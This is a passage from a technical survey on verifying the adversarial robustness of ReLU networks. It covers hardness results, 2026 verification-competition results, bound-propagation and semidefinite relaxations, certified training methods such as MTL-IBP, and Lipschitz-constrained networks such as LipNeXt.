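The results above concern changes to inputs. If the weights may vary within some tolerance instead, removing the ReLUs no longer makes the problem easy. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that finding a harmful change of weights is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

### Estimating the smallest adversarial change

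Even a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example is NP-hard to compute. The proof uses a variant of the 3-SAT network that computes a single number M, the sum of all the clause terms ReLU(c − a − b) and all the terms x − ReLU(2x − 1). If the puzzle has a solution, M is 0 at that solution.

If the puzzle has no solution, M is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding each variable of any input to 0 or 1 makes some clause false. If that clause is, for example, "a or b or not c", then a and b were rounded down and c was rounded up, so the terms for the three variables are a, b and 1 − c. The clause term is at least c − a − b, so the four terms add up to at least 1.

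Suppose the network predicts class A when M is at least 0.5 and class B otherwise. The starting input, where every variable is 0.5, is in class A. If the puzzle has a solution, changing each variable by 0.5 reaches class B. To make class B reachable in every case, we add an input t, which starts at 0 and has no upper limit, and subtract ReLU(t − 100) from M. If the puzzle has no solution, the only way to reach class B is to raise t above 100.

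The smallest adversarial change, measured by the L-infinity distance, is thus at most 0.5 if the puzzle has a solution and more than 100 if it has none. An estimate within a factor of 10 would be at most 5 in the first case and more than 10 in the second, so any method that always came this close would solve 3-SAT. The same argument works for any other fixed factor if 100 is replaced with a large enough number. If P ≠ NP, every fast and sound verifier must therefore certify, for some networks, a radius far smaller than the true one.

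### What verifiers solved in 2026

The verification competition is the best evidence of how exact methods perform in practice. Each instance consists of one network, one specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

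The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (92%) and PyRAT third with 2,679. α,β-CROWN builds on years of research at several universities. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck combines known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as possibly new.

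The table gives the size and results of several benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them. "Solved" covers both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per instance | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
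| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds on average | 180 | 152 | 152 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | about 150,000 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 18 | 16 |

VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, was not the hardest to verify. Some of its instances change only one pixel, which leaves most ReLUs stable, while others change all 150,528 input values.

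### Why 94% is not a success rate

The teams that enter tools vote on the benchmarks, so these instances are not a random sample from networks in use. A benchmark needs votes from at least half of the teams to join the regular track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks. Almost a third of all instances come from safeNLP, whose two networks are tiny. Proposers also adapt networks to suit verifiers. For a benchmark based on the object detector YOLO, they replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one.

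Benchmark proposers often filter the instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a simple bounding method could prove robust, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes bounds without branching, still solved 1,551 instances (46%) across the regular track. Many of the instances left after filtering are therefore easy, at least for current methods.

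One benchmark shows how much the choice of instances can change a verifier's results. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, trained six image classifiers with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (5%) ended without an answer. Kaulen then chose 60 instances for the benchmark, deliberately including some that were slow or unsolved. In the competition, where the limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 and left 22 (37%) undecided.

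An instance also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the specification. On the CORA benchmark, 127 of the 152 solved instances were counterexamples. On a traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances and did not prove the property in any. The competition compares tools on the same problems, so finding out how often a verifier will succeed on a particular deployed network requires running it on that network with the specification that matters.

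### The same function in a harder form

ReLUSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, takes a network and produces a second one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does so by turning stable ReLUs into unstable ones. An identity shows how this can work. For every number z,

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Suppose z lies between 1 and 3 on the region, so ReLU(z) is stable and equals z. Replacing z with the right-hand side leaves the output the same for every input but adds two unstable ReLUs that switch at z = 2. A verifier that bounds them separately loses the fact that they always recombine into z, and may have to split to recover it.

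The competition included 120 instances from ReLUSplitter, some with the original networks and others with altered versions. The altered versions had three times the original time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120, so both could handle the alteration at these sizes. PyRAT solved 94 and SuperSimple 52, but these totals combine original and altered networks, so they do not measure how much the alteration affected each tool.

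The time a proof takes thus depends on both the function a network computes and how the network computes it. Two networks can give the same output on every input and still take very different amounts of time to verify. A network that is hard to verify may therefore have an equivalent form that is easier to verify, although finding that form may also be hard.

### Reusing one proof for the next

Verifiers usually start from scratch on each query, even when thousands of queries concern the same network and image. For example, if an attacker may change any two pixels of a 784-pixel image to any value, there are 306,936 possible pairs, and a verifier may have to check many related sets of them. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied when work on one query can help with others in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*.

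One method stores a template, a box of possible values at an intermediate layer. The verifier proves once that every point in the box leads to an acceptable output. For a later query, it computes the possible values only up to that layer. If they fit inside the box, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

In a network of L layers with the template after layer k, the share of the work saved is roughly

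ρ·(L − k)/L,

where ρ is the share of queries that fit a template. If 60% of queries fit a template after layer 2 of a seven-layer network, for example, the saving is about 43%. Building the templates and comparing queries with them also takes time, so if few queries fit, the method makes verification slower.

Whether queries fit a template depends largely on which ReLUs are stable. A ReLU that is unstable in a query is also unstable in any box that contains the query. If each query has different unstable ReLUs, a box that contains many queries must allow for all of them, and the resulting bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues measured the share of neurons that stay stable across a whole group of queries and found that templates are unlikely to save time when this share is low. The share varied widely with the network and how it was trained.

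Their own tool, FastCert, first tries a small sample of queries, then decides whether to use templates and where to place them. It ran on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method and saved seven hours over the whole set of tests. Templates speed up the calculation of bounds, the incomplete part of verification, but they do not reduce the number of splits when a query needs exponentially many.

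## Faster bounds and the precision they lose

The search in the previous section relied on a fast method that proved h1 + h2 ≤ 3 for the small network, although the sum never exceeds 2. Such methods compute a relaxation, a simpler set or function that encloses the network's true behaviour. If every point in the enclosing set meets the output condition, so does every real output, and the property holds. If some point violates the condition, the network may still never produce that point, so a failed proof can mean either that the property is false or that the bound is too loose.

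### Intervals

Interval bound propagation starts from a lower and an upper limit on every input and computes limits for every unit, layer by layer. Write the limits on a layer's inputs as a centre c and a radius r, so that each value lies between c − r and c + r. For the weighted sums Wv + b, the new limits are

centre = W·c + b, radius = |W|·r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. If these limits put z between l and u, then ReLU(z) lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

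In the small network, x1 and x2 have centre 0 and radius 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. Then h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2, so their sum is at most 4 and m = 2.5 − h1 − h2 is at least −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5. The interval bound is lower because intervals record the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on one another. A sum of 4 would require x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to both equal 2, which would make x1 = 2, outside the square.

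This loss can build up with depth even without ReLUs. Suppose x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1]. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next layer takes half the sum and half the difference of those results, which gives back x1 and x2. The values have not changed, but their intervals have grown to [−2, 2]. After ten repetitions of these two layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

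### Lines instead of intervals

Linear bound propagation bounds each unit by linear functions of the network's inputs, not by fixed numbers. A weighted sum of linear functions is again linear, so the layers in the last example cause no loss at all. Only unstable ReLUs do. If z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, the smallest convex region around the graph of the ReLU is a triangle (a region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points):

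h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

In the small network l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper side is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two upper sides gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The bound is still too weak to prove the property, so the search in the previous section had to split.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN. It keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides with a single line h ≥ α·z, where α is a slope between 0 and 1. With only one line above and one below, the bound on the output remains a single linear expression, however deep the network. To find an upper bound on an output, CROWN works backwards:

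1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the values h in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each h that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each h that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect terms. The result is an expression in the values of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain.

Over a box of radius ε around x0, the largest value of the final expression w·x + k is w·x0 + k + ε·(|w1| + |w2| + …). The lines depend on the bounds l and u, so CROWN must first compute these by running the same procedure on every hidden unit, starting from the first layer. For L layers of n units, the total time grows as L²·n³. For networks with more than 10,000 neurons, Zhang, Weng and colleagues computed a certified radius in about a minute on one processor core.

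CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. In the small network, this rule gives a loose lower bound on h1 + h2. Since u = |l| = 2, α is 1 for both ReLUs, and the bound is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. With α = 0 for both, the bound is 0, which is exact and is also what plain intervals give. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) points out that choosing the best line for each ReLU separately need not give the tightest bound on the output.

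The optimised form, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts all the slopes together by gradient steps to improve the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound whenever the optimisation stops. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), these bounds are competitive with those from linear programs, and graphics processors can compute them efficiently. However, adjusting α cannot improve the bound of 3 on h1 + h2, because that bound uses only the upper lines.

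### The barrier for one ReLU at a time

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that many fast methods, including intervals and CROWN, are weaker versions of one linear program. The program keeps all three sides of the triangle for every ReLU and finds the best bound they allow. No method that encloses each ReLU separately, as a function of its own z, can do better. Many verifiers instead solve a "dual" problem, which adds a penalty for violating each of the network's equations. Salman and colleagues proved that this approach has the same limit for ReLU and most other common activation functions. On the small network, the program also gives a bound of 3, because at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 both sums are 1 and the triangle allows h1 = h2 = 1.5.

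They then spent more than 22 CPU-years solving such programs for classifiers of digits and small photographs. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from an existing faster method, while attacks found adversarial examples at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. Where they also knew the exact share of images with an adversarial example, the bound from the optimal program was not much closer to it than the bound from the faster method. Better algorithms for the same relaxation would therefore have improved the bounds little.

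The barrier does not apply to methods that split the problem into cases, though these may take exponential time. It also does not apply to relaxations that enclose more than one ReLU and its sum.

### Enclosing more at once

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still takes one ReLU at a time but bounds it using its individual inputs, not just their weighted sum. In the small network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) never exceeds 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, h2 never exceeds 1 − x2. The two bounds add up to 2, which is the exact maximum of h1 + h2. The triangle's upper line for h1, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, is the average of the valid bounds 1 + x1 and 1 + x2, so it is never below the smaller of them. A ReLU with many inputs has exponentially many such bounds, and the verifier has to select the useful ones.

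A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several ReLUs together. The sum h1 + h2 is a convex function of x1 and x2, so on the square it cannot rise above a linear function that equals it at all four corners. It is 2 at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 0 at the other two corners, so

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

This works only if the verifier tracks which pairs of sums can occur together. The pairs (z1, z2) fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. If the verifier encloses the diamond in the square where both sums range from −2 to 2, the best joint bound is x1 + 2 again. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of loss geometric. It is worst for L2 regions, since the corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

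Semidefinite relaxations start from an equation that every ReLU satisfies, h² = h·z, which is true because h is either 0 or z. They treat products such as h·z and h1·h2 as new variables. In place of the exact products, they require only that the table of all products be "positive semidefinite", a condition that the products of real numbers always meet. On the small network, one can follow the effect by hand. Write s for h1 + h2 and d for h1 − h2. Adding the equations of the two ReLUs and doubling gives

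s² + d² = 2·s·x1 + 2·d·x2 ≤ 2·s + 2·|d|.

This rearranges to (s − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2, so s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The standard semidefinite relaxation gives the same bound, which is not exact but is enough to prove the property.

The small network has no constants inside its ReLUs, so every bound on h1 + h2 is proportional to the radius of the square. The last column of the table gives the radius, calculated from this proportionality, below which each method proves m > 0, assuming inputs may also lie outside the original square.

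| Relaxation | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Lower bound on m | Proves m > 0 for radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 | 0.62 |
| Triangle for each ReLU (also CROWN) | 3 | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 | 0.09 | 1.04 |
| Each ReLU with both its inputs | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Both ReLUs together | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| True value | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

### What a different network cannot fix

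Many different networks compute the same function. Several theorems limit when choosing among them can make a fast verification method exact.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the output should be negative, positive and negative. If a ReLU network is robust around each point at every radius below 1, half the distance between neighbours, its output must be exactly 0 at −1 and at 1. They proved that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the interval bound for some interval strictly between them includes that output. So, however large the network, there is a region around 0, of radius less than 1, on which its output is always positive but interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

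The theorem applies only when proofs are required at every radius up to the halfway point. Larger networks can avoid this limit at smaller radii, because an earlier theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function, some network approximates it and has interval bounds as close to exact as one likes. Networks with one hidden layer have a stricter limit. If such a network outputs exactly 1 or −1 at each of nine points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, intervals cannot prove it robust at radius 0.5 around all nine, even though a robust network with one hidden layer exists for those points.

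The triangle does better on functions of one input. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network on which the triangle gives exact bounds, while intervals can fail on such functions. With two inputs, the triangle fails even on the maximum of x and y. The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. Their proof considers a region around a point on the line x = y, small enough that each ReLU either never switches there or switches exactly on the line. In that region, the triangle bounds of any such network are no better than those of the obvious one.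 Yet finding the function's maximum on a box doesn't require a verifier, because the function never decreases as x or y increases, so its maximum is at the corner where both are largest.

Enclosing ReLU(x − y) together with y gives the bound ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and hence the exact maximum of 1. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that multi-neuron relaxations can also lose precision. In their example, the first ReLU layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, where u1 and u2 are the first layer's outputs. This sum is at least 1 for every pair the layer can output, but 0 at (1, 1). A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), so a method that handles one layer at a time gives a minimum of 0 or less,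 even if it treats all the neurons in a layer together. Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

Treating several layers jointly does not remove the problem. Even if a relaxation jointly treats any fixed share of the layers below 100%, Mao and colleagues can insert layers that merely copy their inputs until no jointly treated group spans both halves of the network. They checked all their proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. They prove that each relaxation fails badly on some network, but not that it fails on the networks people train.

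They also found two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations exact. The first adds units that clip the output to its true range, but building them requires already knowing that range, which the verifier is supposed to find. The second splits the problem into subproblems. In the worst case, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no more subproblems than a triangle-based search, and sometimes exponentially fewer, but each takes longer to bound.

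### Attempts to get tighter bounds in 2026

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) tried to get most of the benefit of joint bounds with a fraction of the computation. Their method scores the unstable neurons by how much uncertainty they contribute to the output, picks two or three from one layer, and computes joint bounds only for those. They added it to Marabou, an established verifier, where it runs once before the search begins. After that, Marabou uses DeepPoly, a method mathematically identical to CROWN.

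The experiments included 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, some as small as five layers of 100 units, with a time limit of 235 minutes per query.

| First bounding step in Marabou | Queries solved, of 344 | Average time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly alone | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint bounds for a few chosen neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
| Joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

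The averages cover different sets of queries, so they are only a rough guide to speed. On a network with eight layers of 100 units, the partial method solved 98 of 100 queries, DeepPoly solved 33, and the full version, which uses joint bounds for nearly all neurons, solved none. On one unusual network, which multiplies values together, the full version solved all 36 queries and the partial method solved 29. For dozens of easy queries, DeepPoly by itself was fastest because its bounds were already tight enough.

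Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) studied a stronger version of the semidefinite relaxation in *(DNN)²*. If a ReLU has input z and output h, then h and h − z are never negative, so the product of any two such quantities is never negative. Adding these conditions to the relaxation gives a "doubly non-negative" program. On random networks with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output, their method matched the exact answer in 95% of queries. The standard semidefinite bounds were looser, and they loosened further as the networks got wider or deeper.

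A standard solver for the doubly non-negative program ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues therefore replaced the large table of products with a much smaller set of numbers from which one can compute it. Solving time then grew far more slowly, but the solver could now stop at a solution that was only the best in its neighbourhood. The value of such a solution is not a safe bound, because only the relaxation's lowest value is guaranteed to be below the network's true minimum. The researchers added a check that confirms when a solution is the lowest, and it never confirmed a wrong one. The check still requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete method is not yet fast.

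According to Chiu and colleagues, ordinary semidefinite methods become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation handles millions. Their method combines the two for L2 regions. An earlier version enclosed each layer's possible values in an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which fits badly when a layer's weights tilt and squash the region. That version worked well only on networks trained to keep their outputs from changing quickly. The new version keeps the tilted shape. On five ordinary classifiers of digits and small photographs, it raised certified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when combined with branch and bound.

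### Choosing between a loose bound and a tight one

A larger region loosens the bounds in two ways. First, it widens the input range [l, u] of each unstable ReLU, which makes the triangle taller. The triangle's maximum height, at z = 0, is |l|·u/(u − l), so doubling a symmetric range doubles the height. Second, a larger region makes more ReLUs unstable, and each one adds a triangle. Chiu and colleagues note that bound propagation usually becomes less effective as the radius grows, even with case splitting and other refinements.

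Depth makes this worse because errors carry over from each layer to the next. Limits that are too wide in an early layer increase the range of z for later ReLUs, so their triangles are taller and some stable ReLUs appear unstable. In the CROWN experiments, the average certified L-infinity radius for digit classifiers with 1,024 units per layer fell from 0.026 with three layers to 0.010 with four. Part of that drop may be because the deeper network is less robust.

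All these methods are sound, so a verifier can try them from fastest to slowest and stop at the first proof. If linear bounds fail, running an attack helps to choose the next step. If the smallest margin the attack finds is well above 0 and the computed bound is only slightly negative, a tighter relaxation has a good chance of raising the bound above 0. If the bound is far below 0, the verifier will probably have to split the region, or the user will have to accept a smaller one. Training can also make a network easier to bound, even with plain intervals.

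In branch and bound, a tighter relaxation speeds up the search only if solving fewer subproblems saves more time than computing the tighter bounds adds. For the small network, the search in the previous section computed five triangle bounds. Bounding both ReLUs together proves the property in a single step, so it is faster if that step takes less than five times as long as a triangle bound.

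## Training a network so that it can be certified

Verifiers can prove little about a network trained only for accuracy. The robustness property is often false because the region contains an adversarial example. When the property is true, many ReLUs are unstable and the bounds are too loose to prove it. A developer who controls the training can reduce both problems.

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. With two classes and a margin m in favour of the correct one, the usual choice (cross-entropy) is log(1 + e^(−m)). It is near 0 when m is large and positive, and it grows steadily as m falls below 0. To train for robustness, one replaces the loss at x with the worst loss in the perturbation region:

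L*(x) = the maximum of L(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods use an estimate.

### Training on attacks or on bounds

Adversarial training attacks each training image and lowers the loss at the altered image the attack finds. The attack may miss the worst image, so this loss is a lower bound on L*. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers usually can't prove them robust in a reasonable time. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One network withstood attacks on 57.70% of images at an L-infinity ε of 4/255, while the best earlier certified accuracy, on a version with smaller images, was 9.54% at 1/255.

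Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on L*. At every training step, it computes interval bounds and uses the lowest margin they allow in the loss. A layer with weights W turns an interval radius r into |W|·r, so this training favours small weights and discourages large contributions that cancel each other.

In the small network from the earlier sections, the true minimum margin on the square is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. The interval bound is −1.5, which gives a loss of 1.70, so training penalises the network for an error it does not make anywhere on the square. Halving the first layer's weights would raise the interval bound to 0.5, but the network would then respond half as strongly to its inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, pure interval training reached a standard accuracy of 68.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.18% at 2/255.

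### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Interval bounds usually train better networks than tighter relaxations do, even though a tighter relaxation penalises fewer imaginary errors. In the results that De Palma and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training reached 48.94% standard and 34.97% certified accuracy, while a method that also used CROWN's linear bounds reached 46.29% and 33.38%. Such comparisons need some caution, because Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH* that researchers had often evaluated methods with different training schedules and poorly tuned settings.

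*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) traced the effect to two properties of a relaxation other than its tightness: continuity and sensitivity. CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line of a ReLU, for example, is discontinuous. Suppose the ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to 1.01. The rule picks the line h ≥ z for the output h, so the lower bound on h is −1. If a small change in the weights lowers the upper limit of z to 0.99, the rule picks h ≥ 0 and the bound jumps to 0. Training follows the slope of the loss at the current weights, which doesn't account for such jumps. Interval bounds don't have them. High sensitivity means that the loss varies unevenly as the weights change, which suggests many local minima where training can get stuck.

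If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) averages the loss over random changes to the weights, which makes tight relaxations usable for training. Another part of the explanation is that training changes the network to suit the bound. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that earlier work showed interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are tighter, while training with other relaxations does not.

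### Mixing the two losses

The most successful recent methods for L-infinity regions combine an attack with interval bounds. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, simply takes a weighted average:

L_α(x) = (1 − α)·L(x_adv) + α·L_IBP(x),

where x_adv is the altered image that the attack found, L_IBP is the loss computed from interval bounds, and α is between 0 and 1. In the small network, an attack that finds the corner (1, 1) gives a loss of 0.47. With α = 0.5 the combined loss is 1.09, and with α = 0.01 it is 0.49.

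The combined loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still sound because a separate verifier issues them after training, usually by branch and bound. The interval term only has to make the network easy enough for that verifier to check. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% standard and 63.24% certified accuracy, 12 and 7 points above pure interval training. The best values of α at 2/255 were between 0.001 and 0.01. At 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, the best value was about 0.5.

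De Palma and colleagues also tested the common assumption that a loss closer to the true worst case trains a better network. They estimated the worst case by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each pair of classes. The best networks at 2/255 came from losses that overestimated this value, and the best at 8/255 came from losses that underestimated it. Developers therefore have to find α by trial. De Palma and colleagues followed common practice and tuned their settings on the test images, which tends to make the reported accuracies slightly too high.

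Two methods from 2026 add a "teacher", an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma, in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the new network to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis and colleagues train it to give the attacked version of each image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. In a like-for-like comparison, imitating the probabilities raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 points over imitating the hidden layer.

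### What certification costs in 2026

Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy of the six MTL-IBP networks behind Kaulen's competition benchmark, "Challenging Certified Training". CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and TinyImageNet contains photographs from 200 classes. The last column gives the number of test images, out of 10,000, on which the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit.

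| Dataset and L-infinity ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

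One drawback of this training is lower accuracy, even on unaltered images. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, while the network trained for 8/255 gets 57%.

The other drawback is computing time. The 2,994 timeouts in the table used about 35 days of machine time without producing an answer. A deployed system that needed a certificate for each new image would also have to run the verifier on each one.

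Timeouts make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard one's, but its timeout rate is almost 8 points higher. If all the images that timed out are robust, the wide network is robust on 74.6% of images and the standard one on 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to prove it. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck for this reason.

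At 8/255, a faster verifier would hardly help. The standard network is correct but not certified on 21.7% of the images, and timeouts account for at most 1.3 percentage points of that. On the rest, the verifier found a counterexample, so certifying those images would require a different network.

### Limiting sensitivity by design

Another approach avoids the search altogether. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. If the margin m has this property, then for every x′ within ε of x,

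m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K·ε.

If the margin m(x) has Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation of size ε lowers it by at most Kε. The margin therefore stays positive whenever ε < m(x)/K, so m(x)/K is a certified radius. With more than two classes, there is one margin for each wrong class, and the certified radius is the smallest of the radii these give. If the vector of scores has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two scores has a constant of at most √2. A lead of 0.4 over the runner-up then certifies a radius of 0.4/√2, or about 0.28.

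Once K is known, issuing a certificate takes little more computation than running the network once (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports times of milliseconds per input and checks a test set of 500,000 examples. Murray's check adds an allowance for rounding errors, which the inequality above ignores.

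A small K is hard to find. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. In L2 distance, the constant of a layer of weighted sums is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1. In the small network, each of the two layers of weights has a spectral norm of √2, so K = 2. At the centre, m = 2.5, which gives a certified L2 radius of 1.25. This radius is exact, because m reaches 0 at (1.25, 0).

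The bound is exact here partly because the first layer lengthens every vector by the same factor. Layers usually stretch some directions more than others, and the most stretched directions of successive layers do not line up, so the product overestimates the true constant. If each of ten layers doubles the overestimate, the certified radius is 1,024 times too small.

Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Keeping these matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, which limited most of these networks to a few tens of millions of parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update each matrix by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal matrix, and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also proved that a convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels, can preserve all distances on a single channel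 with wrapped image edges only if it does nothing more than shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions by shifting some channels by one pixel and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices. It replaces ReLU by taking the absolute value of some channels.

The table shows the LipNeXt results alongside those for L-infinity regions. De Palma and colleagues report the results for SortNet, an earlier architecture designed to be robust under L-infinity distance.

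| Dataset | Distance and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | CNN-7 (MTL-IBP) | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | CNN-7 (MTL-IBP) | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% |
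| TinyImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | CNN-7 (MTL-IBP) | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |

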